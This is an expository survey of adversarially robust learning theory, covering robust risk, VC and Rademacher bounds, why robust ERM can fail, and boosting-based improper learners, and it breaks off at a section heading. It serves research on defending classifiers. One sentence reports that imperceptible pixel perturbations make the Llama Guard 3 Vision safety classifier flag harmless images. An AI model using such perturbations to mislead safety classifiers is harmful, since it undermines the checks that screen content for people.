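# Learnability results and provable guarantees against adversarial examples

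## What would a provable guarantee against adversarial examples say?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph, after training on labelled examples. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that very accurate image classifiers fail on such inputs, and they have proposed many defences. Stronger attacks later broke many of these, as *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) recounts. Those failures are a large part of the reason for wanting a proof. The mathematics for such proofs comes from learning theory, the study of what a program can learn from a limited number of examples.

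The best-known example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value up or down by .007, which for GoogLeNet, the network they used, corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*.

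Goodfellow and colleagues explain how small changes can have large effects by starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Shifting each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is m, this equals εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. For a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of .25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way. Recent systems still have this weakness. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), imperceptible changes of at most 8/255 per pixel cause Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens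 images for unsafe content, to flag harmless images.

### The perturbation set and the robust risk

A proof must specify exactly what the adversary may do. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) assigns each input x a perturbation set U(x), which contains every input the adversary may substitute for x after training. For images, U(x) is usually the set of all images whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a fixed amount r. The theory requires only that U(x) be non-empty, so it could also contain rotations of a photograph or rewordings of an email. The adversary does not alter the training examples. Altering them is a separate problem, called poisoning.

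Examples (x, y), each an input with its label, come at random from an unknown distribution D. The robust risk of a classifier h is

R_U(h) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y ].

Hanneke and Shaeiri give the example of medical images, where y = 1 if the scan shows a certain abnormality. A robust risk of 0.02 would mean that for 98% of scans, no allowed change to the image produces a wrong reading. If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

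The formula depends only on whether a bad z exists. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out that finding one may be computationally infeasible. A low robust risk therefore protects even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but a high robust risk does not show that any real attacker would succeed.

### PAC learning and the VC dimension

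Since D is unknown, nobody can compute the robust risk directly. The learner has only a sample of m examples drawn independently from D. What one can reasonably ask of it is PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), a notion that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Fix a class H of classifiers as a benchmark, an error allowance ε and a failure probability δ. A learner robustly PAC learns H if some sample size m, which may depend on ε and δ but not on D, is enough for its output h to satisfy

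R_U(h) ≤ (lowest robust risk of any classifier in H) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D may be. The δ is there because a sample can be unlucky, and the ε because a finite sample cannot pin a classifier down exactly. Ordinary PAC learning is the case where U(x) contains only x.

Thresholds on a line are a simple example. The threshold t labels x as 1 if x ≥ t and as 0 otherwise. Suppose that some threshold t* is always right, and that the learner returns any threshold that fits its sample. Consider two stretches of the line, one just left of t* and one just right of it, each with probability ε. Once the sample has a point in each stretch, every threshold that fits the sample lies between those two points, so it errs with probability at most ε. All m examples miss a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m, so the learner's error exceeds ε with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^m,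 which is less than 2e^(−εm). For ε = 0.01, 369 examples are enough to keep this probability below δ = 0.05.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, extends this reasoning to other classes. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, because t can go on either side of it. They can't shatter any pair a < b, because no threshold labels a as 1 and b as 0, so thresholds have d = 1.

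Halfspaces in the plane, which label everything on one side of a straight line as 1, have d = 3. They shatter the three corners of a triangle, since a line can separate any corner from the other two, but they cannot shatter any set of four points. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) explains why in two cases. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

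A class H of VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d of the 2^m possible labellings of m points once m ≥ d. Because there are so few labellings, the error rate of every member of H on a large enough sample is close to its true error rate, a property called uniform convergence. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a member of H with the fewest mistakes on the sample, therefore PAC learns every class of finite VC dimension. No learner can PAC learn a class of infinite VC dimension. If some member of H makes no errors, any learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and ERM needs at most a factor of log(1/ε) more.

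### Minimising the robust risk on a sample

The robust counterpart of ERM is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which returns a member of H that some allowed perturbation can cause to misclassify the fewest training examples. Adversarial training, arguably the most successful defence in practice, approximates RERM by training the network on attacked versions of its examples. The attack may fail to find the worst perturbation, and the training may fail to find the best network. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) therefore treats RERM as an idealised black box that adversarial training implements only heuristically.

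Suppose six points lie on a line, with label 0 at 0, 1 and 3 and label 1 at 6, 8 and 9. The adversary may move a point by at most r. For each of three thresholds, the adversary can break the following number of points.

| Threshold | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three fit the original data perfectly. At radius 1, the adversary can move the point 3 to 4, which the threshold 3.5 labels as 1. That threshold has an empirical error of zero but an empirical robust risk of 1/6. RERM would choose 4.5 or any other threshold above 4 and up to 5.

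At radius 2, no threshold withstands every attack, because the adversary can move both 3 and 6 to 4.5, and a classifier must give 4.5 a single label. RERM now selects 3.5 or 5.5, where attacks can cause one error, rather than the middle threshold, where they can cause two.

Learning theorists distinguish the realizable setting, where some classifier in H has zero robust risk, from the agnostic setting, where there may be no such classifier and the learner is compared with the best one in H. Robust realizability is a strong assumption. The six points are perfectly separable in the ordinary sense, but at a radius of 2 no classifier in H has zero robust risk on them.

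For thresholds in the realizable setting, robustness requires no extra examples. The argument uses two groups of examples: those with label 0 nearest the boundary and those with label 1 nearest the boundary, each up to a total probability of ε. Once the sample includes one example from each group, a threshold that RERM returns can fail only inside one of the two groups, so 369 examples suffice as before. This argument relies on the order of points along a line, so it is no reason to expect the same result for other classes.

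ERM and RERM are proper learners, meaning their output always belongs to H. An improper learner may return anything, usually a majority vote, but it is still compared with the best member of H. A majority vote of three thresholds is just the middle threshold, but a vote of three halfspaces can have a bent boundary that no single halfspace has. This freedom matters much more in robust learning than in ordinary learning, where, according to Gourdeau, it reduces the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor, though it can make an otherwise intractable computation feasible.

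### Theorems, certificates and estimates

"Provable robustness" has more than one meaning. A PAC theorem is a guarantee about a learner that holds for every distribution and before anyone has collected data, but it does not identify any input on which the resulting classifier is safe. In the agnostic setting, the classifier may still be poor. If the best member of H has a robust risk of 0.40, a learner that reaches 0.41 meets the guarantee for ε = 0.01.

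A certificate proves that no z in U(x) changes a particular trained classifier's prediction at a particular input x, but not that the prediction is correct. Linear classifiers are easy to certify. An adversary who can shift each pixel by up to ε changes the total by at most ε‖w‖₁, so any input whose total is further than that from the cut-off is safe. In the six-point example, the threshold 3.5 has a certificate at the input 8 for every radius up to 4.5. Deep networks are far harder to certify. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that provable defences have been hard to scale to large networks and to datasets such as ImageNet, although randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, makes this easier.

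The remaining option is to estimate the robust risk from held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the learner never used. If an evaluator could check every z in U(x), a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would put the fraction of broken examples among 1,000 held-out ones within about 4.3 percentage points of the true robust risk, with 95% probability. In practice the evaluator runs an attack, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no other attack would succeed, so the measured risk can be far below the true risk. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a network's error rate on handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9% under one quick attack. Later benchmarks used stronger attacks. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) reports that, as of 2020, the best robust accuracy was about 66% on the small images of CIFAR-10 and 38% on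 ImageNet.

Certificates fix this weakness. If a classifier is correct and certified on 600 of 1,000 held-out examples, its robust risk is at most 40%, give or take sampling error, and no stronger attack can invalidate that bound.

### What counts as a failure

So far, a failure has meant that h(z) differs from y, the label of the original input. Other definitions exist, and Diochnos and colleagues sorted them by what each compares h(z) with. Below, c is the true labelling rule.

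- Original-label failure: h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in U(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance definition.
- True-label failure: h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x), so that the classifier is wrong about the perturbed point itself. Their name for it is the error-region definition.
- Prediction-change failure: h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z within distance r of x, whether or not h(x) was correct.

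If h labels x correctly and the true label is constant across U(x), the three coincide. Otherwise they can give opposite results. Suppose the true rule behind the six points is the threshold 5, the radius is 1, and a new input is 5.5. Its true label is 1, and the adversary can move it anywhere between 4.5 and 6.5.

| Classifier | Original-label | True-label | Prediction-change |
|---|---|---|---|
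| Threshold 5 (the true rule) | fails | passes | fails |
| Threshold 4 | passes | fails | passes |
| Threshold 7 | fails | fails | passes |

The true rule fails two of the three definitions because it correctly changes its answer at 5. Threshold 4 passes both because it gives the wrong answer between 4.5 and 5. Threshold 7 labels the whole range 0, so its answer never changes within the range but is wrong for most of it.

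A classifier can look much more robust under one definition of an adversarial example than under another. Diochnos and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, rules that output 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1, for uniformly random strings of bits. Suppose the learned rule lists 100 bits and the true rule lists only 4. About half of the 100 bits are 0 in a typical input, so an adversary must flip about 50 on average before the learned rule changes its answer. By their theorem, an average of at most five flips is enough to reach a string on which the learned rule is wrong.

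Gourdeau gives a more extreme example, the parity functions, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. By the original-label definition, the perfect classifier therefore has a robust risk of 1 against an adversary who can flip one bit, while a classifier that always answers 0 has a robust risk of 1/2 under the uniform distribution.

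Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the true-label definition should be the default. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets it aside for a practical reason: perturbed points usually come without labels, so it can't be measured, whereas the original-label definition needs only a labelled sample. Most of the learnability theorems use the original-label definition, as does the formula for robust risk above. This seems reasonable for photographs and imperceptible changes, since a photo of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels change by .007. Gourdeau contrasts CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs are far apart, with handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. If the radius is large enough to allow those strokes, a guarantee under the original-label definition would require the classifier to label that 8 as a 3.

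### Existence, examples and computation

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist. Finding one may take too much training data. There may be enough data, but the computation may be intractable. Or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

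A full guarantee has to rule out the first three, which takes separate arguments about whether a robust classifier exists, how many examples it takes to find one, and how much computation. Settling one of these questions can leave the others open. At radius 2, no robust threshold exists for the six points, and more data of the same kind would not create one, yet a PAC theorem for thresholds in the agnostic setting would still hold. A bound on the number of examples often assumes that the learner can carry out RERM exactly. Even if a few hundred examples are enough, learning is impractical if a single call to RERM would take centuries. Montasser's 2026 analysis therefore counts the calls to RERM separately from the examples.

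## Why can training on worst-case perturbations fail with unlimited data?

Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) picks the classifier with the lowest error on adversarially perturbed training examples. Uniform convergence normally ensures that this classifier does about as well on new perturbed inputs, but an adversary can make uniform convergence fail even for a class of VC dimension 1.

### Uniform convergence and the robust loss class

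For a single classifier, fixed before anyone draws the sample, the adversary causes no difficulty. Its robust risk on the sample is an average of m independent zeros and ones, so by Hoeffding's inequality it is close to the true robust risk. But a learner chooses its classifier after seeing the sample, and in a large class some poor classifier may look good by luck. Uniform convergence rules this out: with high probability, the two risks then differ by at most ε for every classifier in H at once. If ĥ is the output of RERM, h* the best classifier in H and R̂_U the robust risk on the sample, then

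R_U(ĥ) ≤ R̂_U(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂_U(h*) + ε ≤ R_U(h*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because RERM minimises R̂_U.

Uniform convergence holds for the ordinary error rate because H can label m examples in at most (em/d)^d ways, and those labels determine every mistake. With an adversary, whether h fails on x depends on its labels throughout U(x), which is usually an infinite set, so this bound no longer limits the number of failure patterns.

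The relevant quantity is instead the VC dimension of the robust loss class. For each h in H, this class contains the function that equals 1 on (x, y) if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. If its VC dimension is finite, RERM robustly PAC learns H with a number of examples that grows linearly with that dimension. However, Montasser and colleagues constructed classes with d = 1 whose robust loss class has an arbitrarily large VC dimension.

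### Failures that no two classifiers share

The construction works with just two inputs on a line, 0 and 10, both with label 1. The adversary may move an input by at most 1. Four classifiers each label every point on the line 1, except where noted below.

| Classifier | Points it labels 0 | Fails on input 0 | Fails on input 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | no | no |
| B | 0.3 | yes | no |
| C | 10.3 | no | yes |
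| D | 0.6 and 10.6 | yes | yes |

All four patterns of failure occur, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. The classifiers themselves shatter no pair of points, so their VC dimension is 1. The points 0.6 and 10.6 always get the same label, no classifier labels both points in any other exceptional pair 0, and every classifier labels all non-exceptional points 1.

With m inputs there are 2^m classifiers, one for each set of inputs on which a classifier can fail under perturbation. Each input needs 2^(m−1) exceptional points nearby, and an interval contains enough points for any m. All these classifiers label every original input correctly, so they have zero standard error.

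This alone does not defeat RERM, because classifier A never fails and a sensible learner could return it. Montasser and colleagues therefore removed the classifiers that fail on too few inputs. In a small example, the inputs are 0, 10 and 20, and each of three classifiers has one exceptional point near a different input. The distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of two inputs and none on the third, so the classifier that fails only on the third has zero robust risk.

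Suppose the learner sees one example, the input 0. It can discard the classifier that fails there, but it cannot tell whether the other input in use is 10 or 20. A wrong guess gives a robust risk of 1/2. If 10 and 20 are equally likely, the expected robust risk is 1/4, and no rule for choosing among the three classifiers does better.

The general version has 3m inputs, keeps only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them, and uses distributions that are uniform over 2m of the inputs. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the 2m inputs. Its classifier must fail on m of the 3m inputs, and each unseen input has at least an even chance of being among the 2m. The expected robust risk, averaged over the possible distributions, is therefore again at least 1/4, so some distribution has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4. For that distribution, the robust risk exceeds 1/8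 with probability at least 1/7. If this probability p were below 1/7, the expected risk would be at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is less than 1/4.

The class constructed so far depends on the sample size m, so a larger sample would solve the problem. Montasser and colleagues removed this dependence by building one such class for every m, each on its own group of inputs far from the others, and taking the union. Each classifier labels the inputs in every other group 0, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from another group's class. The union still has VC dimension 1. For every m and every proper learner, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the union has zero robust risk, but the learner's output has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Therefore, no proper learner can robustly PAC learn this class, even in the realizable setting.

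Training can fail with "unlimited data" in the sense that no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution. Each distribution in the proof involves only 2m inputs, and once the sample contains all of them, RERM returns a classifier with zero robust risk. For 200 inputs, this takes about 1,200 draws on average. But for any number of examples, there is a distribution with too many inputs for that number to be enough. Someone who doesn't know the distribution can therefore never tell from zero robust risk on the sample that the true robust risk is low.

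The theorem covers any rule that returns a member of H, so adding a penalty term or replacing the zero-one loss with a smoother one does not help. The 2022 paper *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* found the same arbitrarily large gap between a class and its loss class for some natural relaxations of the robust loss.

Montasser attributes the failure to the adversary choosing a perturbed input z after seeing the classifier. If z is fixed before RERM is run on each of many fresh samples, typically only a small fraction of the resulting classifiers, about d/m up to logarithmic factors, mislabel it. But each classifier may mislabel a different point of U(x), and the adversary can choose that point. In the three-input example, a majority vote of the three classifiers labels everything 1 and never fails. Improper learners can avoid the failure in a similar way.

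### Classes and attacks for which RERM is enough

Training on worst-case perturbations can learn halfspaces robustly, given enough data. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved that for halfspaces over n coordinates, the robust loss class has VC dimension n + 1, the same as the halfspaces themselves. This holds for every attack whose perturbations are bounded in an ℓ_p norm with p ≥ 1, including a limit on the change to each pixel (p = ∞) or on Euclidean distance (p = 2).

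The argument uses the distance from each example to the halfspace's boundary, measured in the attack's norm and negative if the example is on the wrong side. An attack of radius r on an example fails if this distance exceeds r. With the weights w scaled suitably, the distances for k fixed examples are linear in the n weights and the cut-off, so the vector of distances lies in a subspace of at most n + 1 dimensions.

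If k > n + 1, some non-zero vector v is perpendicular to that subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero. Subtracting r from every distance gives a vector u with v·u ≤ 0. If u had the same pattern of signs as v, v·u would be positive, so that pattern of survivals and failures never occurs. Therefore, the robust loss class cannot shatter n + 2 examples.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a more general condition. A classifier's margin region is the set of inputs whose predicted label some allowed perturbation changes. If both the class and its collection of margin regions have finite VC dimension, a proper learner exists. Linear classifiers under ℓ_p attacks meet this condition. In the two-input example above, all four classifiers label both original inputs correctly, and the failure comes entirely from their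 margin regions, which pick out every subset of the two inputs.

RERM also works when each U(x) has at most k members, as when a spammer can choose among k rewordings of an email. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gave a bound that grows with k log k, and Montasser credits a later version with showing that a single RERM call needs only about d log(k)/ε examples. The logarithm comes from a short counting proof in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022). A set of m examples has at most km perturbed versions, which H can label in at most (ekm/d)^d ways. These labels determine which examples a classifier fails on, so the robust loss class can shatter m examples only if 2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d, which limits m to the order of d log k. For d = 10, the inequality allows about 153 examples when k is a thousand and about 260 when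 k is a million.

A proper learner can't always avoid this logarithm. In the construction above, m inputs need 2^(m−1) exceptional points each, so perturbation sets of 1,025 points allow at most 11 inputs. The gap can grow without limit only if the size of the perturbation sets can too.

Digital images have finite perturbation sets, but the sets are too large for this to help much. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and a change of up to 8/255 leaves 17 options for most of them. The number of perturbations, k, is therefore about 17^3072, and its base-2 logarithm is roughly 12,600. Multiplying a network's VC dimension by this logarithm gives a sample size larger than any dataset.

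### Rademacher complexity and the number of pixels

VC bounds for networks usually grow with the number of weights. Rademacher complexity can give tighter bounds because it depends on the size of the weights and the data. To define it, attach a random sign σ_i = ±1 to each of the m training examples and ask how well the best function in a class F can match the signs:

Rad(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/m) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ].

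A class that can fit random noise has a high value. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

true risk ≤ risk on the sample + 2 Rad + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)),

where Rad is the complexity of the class of losses. The same bound holds under attack if each loss is the worst over U(x). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is only about 0.018, so the complexity decides whether the bound is useful.

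Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, calculated the adversarial Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers whose weights have ℓ_p norm at most W, when the adversary can shift each of n pixels by up to r. With m training examples, the attack adds at most rW·n^(1/q)/√m to the ordinary complexity, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. They also proved that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one and at least a constant fraction of this extra term. The extra term grows with √n when p = 2 and doesn't depend on n when p = 1.

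*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended the result to attacks measured in any ℓ_s norm with s ≥ 1. The worst attack lowers a linear classifier's score for the correct label by exactly r times a norm of the weights, so the extra term is simple to bound. It contains the factor max(n^(1 − 1/s − 1/p), 1), where n is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

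| Norm that limits the weights | Attack limits each pixel (s = ∞) | Attack limits Euclidean distance (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ_2 | 55 | 1 |
| ℓ_∞ | 3,072 | 55 |

In practice, this suggests penalising the weights in a norm that suits the attack, such as ℓ_1 against pixelwise changes. In experiments on handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ_1 penalty reduced the gap between training and test performance under attack, and that the gap grew with the number of pixels.

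The factor of 55 overstates the penalty, because the ordinary complexity can also grow with the number of pixels. If pixel values are typically around 0.5, the ordinary complexity for ℓ_2-limited weights is about 0.5W√(n/m), and an attack with r = 8/255 increases it by less than a tenth. The penalty is severe when the inputs are small compared with √n, for instance when most of their entries are close to zero.

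The bounds for networks are much weaker. Yin and colleagues proved that adversarial complexity grows at least with r√(n/m) for networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms is limited (a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector). They contrast this with a known upper bound for ordinary learning that depends only logarithmically on dimension. The two bounds are not quite comparable, because the upper bound also requires a limit on a second norm of the weights.

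Awasthi and colleagues' upper bound for networks with n inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons contains the factor 1 + √(n(N + 1) log 36). For 784-pixel digits and 100 neurons, this factor is about 534, and offsetting it would take about 285,000 times as many examples. For deeper networks, *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. With ten million weights and 50,000 examples, its leading factors exceed 300 before they are multiplied by the norms of the layers. Because the risk cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless those norms are tiny.

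### How artificial are the bad classes?

The gap between a class and its robust loss class can be large even without classifiers that nobody would choose to train, such as those that are right everywhere except at a few carefully placed, isolated points. Cullina and colleagues give a simpler example on the grid of points with n whole-number coordinates, where each classifier labels a single grid point 1 and all others 0. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1.

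In two dimensions, take the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 0. The classifier with special point (0, 0) fails on both, (0, 1) only on the first, (1, 0) only on the second, and (1, 1) on neither. In n dimensions, the robust loss class shatters n examples, although the classifiers have VC dimension 1. The robust loss class still has finite VC dimension, because a classifier fails on an input with label 0 exactly when the input lies in a cube around its special point, and boxes in n dimensions have VC dimension 2n. RERM therefore learns this class, but the available guarantee requires more examples than without an adversary.

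*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) similarly proves that neural networks of a fixed architecture have finite VC dimension if their formulas belong to an o-minimal structure. Such a structure is a family of well-behaved sets and functions that excludes endless oscillation. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, meet this condition.

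The theorem concerns ordinary learning, but its reasoning extends to the robust loss. The condition that some z within distance r of x gets the wrong label only adds an existential quantifier ("there is a z") to the formula, which o-minimal structures allow. For a fixed ReLU architecture and a standard ℓ_p attack with p = 1, 2 or ∞, the robust loss class therefore has finite VC dimension, so exact RERM is a robust PAC learner and the infinite gap in the impossibility theorem cannot arise. A finite gap could still be very large, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether interesting classes of networks have a large one.

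The theorem shows that finite VC dimension alone is not enough to prove that adversarial training works, but it does not predict whether training will fail in a particular case. A proof must also use some property of the architecture, the perturbation set or the data. Better optimisation would not change this, because the theorem already assumes that the learner can minimise the robust risk on the sample exactly.

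Adversarial training often leaves a large gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. Yin and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network with 96% robust accuracy on training images and 47% on test images. Montasser regards the theorem as the theoretical counterpart of such gaps. They are similar, but the similarity doesn't identify the cause, because a gap this large can also arise when the sample is too small and RERM would succeed with more data.

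The theorem's restriction to proper learners also limits its implications for practice. An engineer who trains a large network, hoping to match the best small one, is an improper learner with respect to the small networks, so the theorem doesn't rule out success.

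## How did boosting first prove that robust learning is possible?

The impossibility theorem covers only learners that return a member of H. In the same 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, some improper learner, which may return a classifier outside H, robustly PAC learns the class. Their learner uses boosting to build a majority vote. It picks classifiers in sequence, each time giving more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong.

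### A robust vote of fragile classifiers

Suppose the input 0 has label 1 and the adversary may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Each of three classifiers assigns label 1 to all but one point in this range.

| Perturbed input | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| any other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The adversary can defeat A, B or C alone because each is wrong at some allowed perturbation. Their majority vote is still right because no perturbation makes two of them wrong. For a majority vote to be robust on an example, more than half of its members must be right at each allowed perturbation, but they can be different members each time.

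Montasser describes this as swapping the order of two operations. The average robust loss of the three classifiers is 1 because the adversary can choose a different point to fool each one. Against their vote, the adversary has to choose a single point, and even at the worst point only one of the three is wrong.

Voting doesn't help when the classifiers make the same mistakes. If B also mislabelled −0.8, the adversary could move the input there and the vote would be wrong. The learner therefore needs classifiers that make mistakes on different points, and it can find them by reweighting the perturbed points.

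### Finitely many perturbations as a game

*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) had already used reweighting for the case where each input has at most k perturbations. One of its examples is a program that decides which employees deserve a bonus, using records that a manager can alter in limited ways, such as rounding the hours worked.

They treated learning as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The learner chooses a probability distribution Q over H, and the adversary chooses, for each input x, a probability distribution over U(x). Write P for all the adversary's distributions together. The learner's loss is the probability that a classifier drawn from Q mislabels a perturbed input drawn from P. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference who commits first:

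min over Q of max over P of the loss = max over P of min over Q of the loss.

In the three-classifier example, both sides equal 1/3. The learner can keep the loss at or below 1/3 by choosing A, B and C with equal probability, and the adversary can keep it at or above 1/3 by choosing the three bad points with equal probability.

The swap matters because, once P is fixed, the learner only has to find the classifier with the fewest errors on a weighted list of perturbed points, which is ordinary ERM. This leads to the following algorithm.

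1. Give every perturbation of every training example a weight of 1.
2. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 within each example, and run ERM on the weighted points.
3. Multiply the weight of each point that the new classifier gets wrong by 1 + η, for a small η.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then label each new input with one of the T classifiers, chosen at random.

If ERM returns A in the first round of the example, the weight on the point −0.8 rises, so ERM returns B or C in the second round and the other in the third. After the third round, the three bad points have equal weights again, and the cycle repeats.

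Feige and colleagues proved that T = 4m ln(k)/ε² rounds on m training examples bring both players within ε of their optimal strategies for that sample. For a finite hypothesis class H, on the order of log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴ examples are enough for the result to hold on new inputs. Attias and colleagues later extended the guarantee to infinite classes of finite VC dimension and improved the sample size's dependence on ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε².

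The guarantee assumes that the adversary chooses its perturbation before the learner draws a classifier. A majority vote over the same T classifiers doesn't need this assumption. It fails on an example only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong on the same perturbation of it, so its robust risk is at most twice the learner's loss in the game.

The dependence on k is a bigger limitation because most of the theory uses infinite perturbation sets. To remove this dependence, Montasser and colleagues counted perturbed points by how the classifiers label them.

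### The dual VC dimension

The labels that classifiers in H assign to points form a table with a row for each classifier and a column for each point. The VC dimension d is the largest number of columns on which the rows include every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The dual VC dimension d* is defined the same way, with rows and columns swapped.

With the thresholds 2 and 5, the point 0 gets the labels (0, 0), the point 3 gets (1, 0) and the point 7 gets (1, 1). No point gets (0, 1), because anything past 5 is also past 2. The same holds for any two thresholds, so d* = 1. For halfspaces in the plane, two crossing lines create four regions, one for each pattern. Three lines create at most seven regions, fewer than the eight patterns, so d* = 2.

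The dual dimension can also be far larger than d. For example, a class of three classifiers on eight points, with one point for each pattern of three labels, has d* = 3 but d = 1, because shattering two points requires four classifiers. The same construction with 2^(d+1) − 1 classifiers gives d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for any d.

Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is always less than 2^(d+1). Suppose that the points showed every pattern of labels on 2^(d+1) classifiers. We can number these classifiers in binary, using d + 1 digits. For each digit position, there would be a point that every classifier labels with the digit in that position of its own number. The class would then shatter these d + 1 points, which is impossible because its VC dimension is d.

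### Building the vote

The 2019 proof starts with the realizable setting and adapts a construction for ordinary learning from *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015).

The learner first runs RERM on every subset of q training examples, where q is a fixed multiple of d. With m examples, this produces a pool of at most (em/q)^q classifiers. Each correctly classifies every perturbation of its own q examples but may fail on any of the other training examples.

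The learner then lists all perturbations of all training examples, each with the label of its original. The list is usually infinite, but only classifiers from the pool will vote, so two perturbed points with the same label are interchangeable if each classifier in the pool makes the same prediction on both. The learner keeps one point from each group of interchangeable points. In the three-classifier example, it can replace the whole interval with four points: −0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and any other point in the interval.

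The bound on how many ways a class can label a set of points also applies with the roles of points and classifiers swapped, so a pool of M classifiers leaves at most (eM/d*)^(d*) kinds of point for each label. Let N be the total number of points kept. A vote among the pool's classifiers that is right at all N points is right at every perturbation of every training example.

Boosting works only if, for every weighting of the N points, some classifier in the pool has a weighted error below 1/3. By ordinary VC theory, if q is large enough, then for each weighting there are q points such that any member of H that labels them all correctly has a weighted error below 1/3. Each of these points is a perturbation of a training example. RERM, run on those training examples, outputs a classifier that labels all their perturbations correctly, including the q points, so its weighted error is below 1/3.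 This classifier is in the pool. The proof doesn't require it to be robust on the other training examples, and it may well fail under attack on most of them.

The boosting algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it takes a classifier with a weighted error below 1/3 and multiplies the weight of every point that this classifier gets right by e^(−2α). After T rounds, the fraction of the chosen classifiers that are right is, at every one of the N points, at least

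2/3 − 2α/3 − ln(N)/(2αT).

With α = 1/12 and T = 108 ln N, this equals 5/9, so the majority vote has zero robust risk on the sample, with some margin.

The number of voters still grows with the sample, because N does. To reduce it, the learner keeps a random selection of the T voters. The majority stays correct at a point if the fraction of correct votes there falls by less than 1/18, since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the N points separately, would require about 162 ln N voters, more than the original T. The dual VC dimension, d*, gives a better bound. If the voters are treated as a random sample and the points as classifiers, uniform convergence shows that on the order of d* voters are enough for all points at once, however large N is.

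### Sample compression

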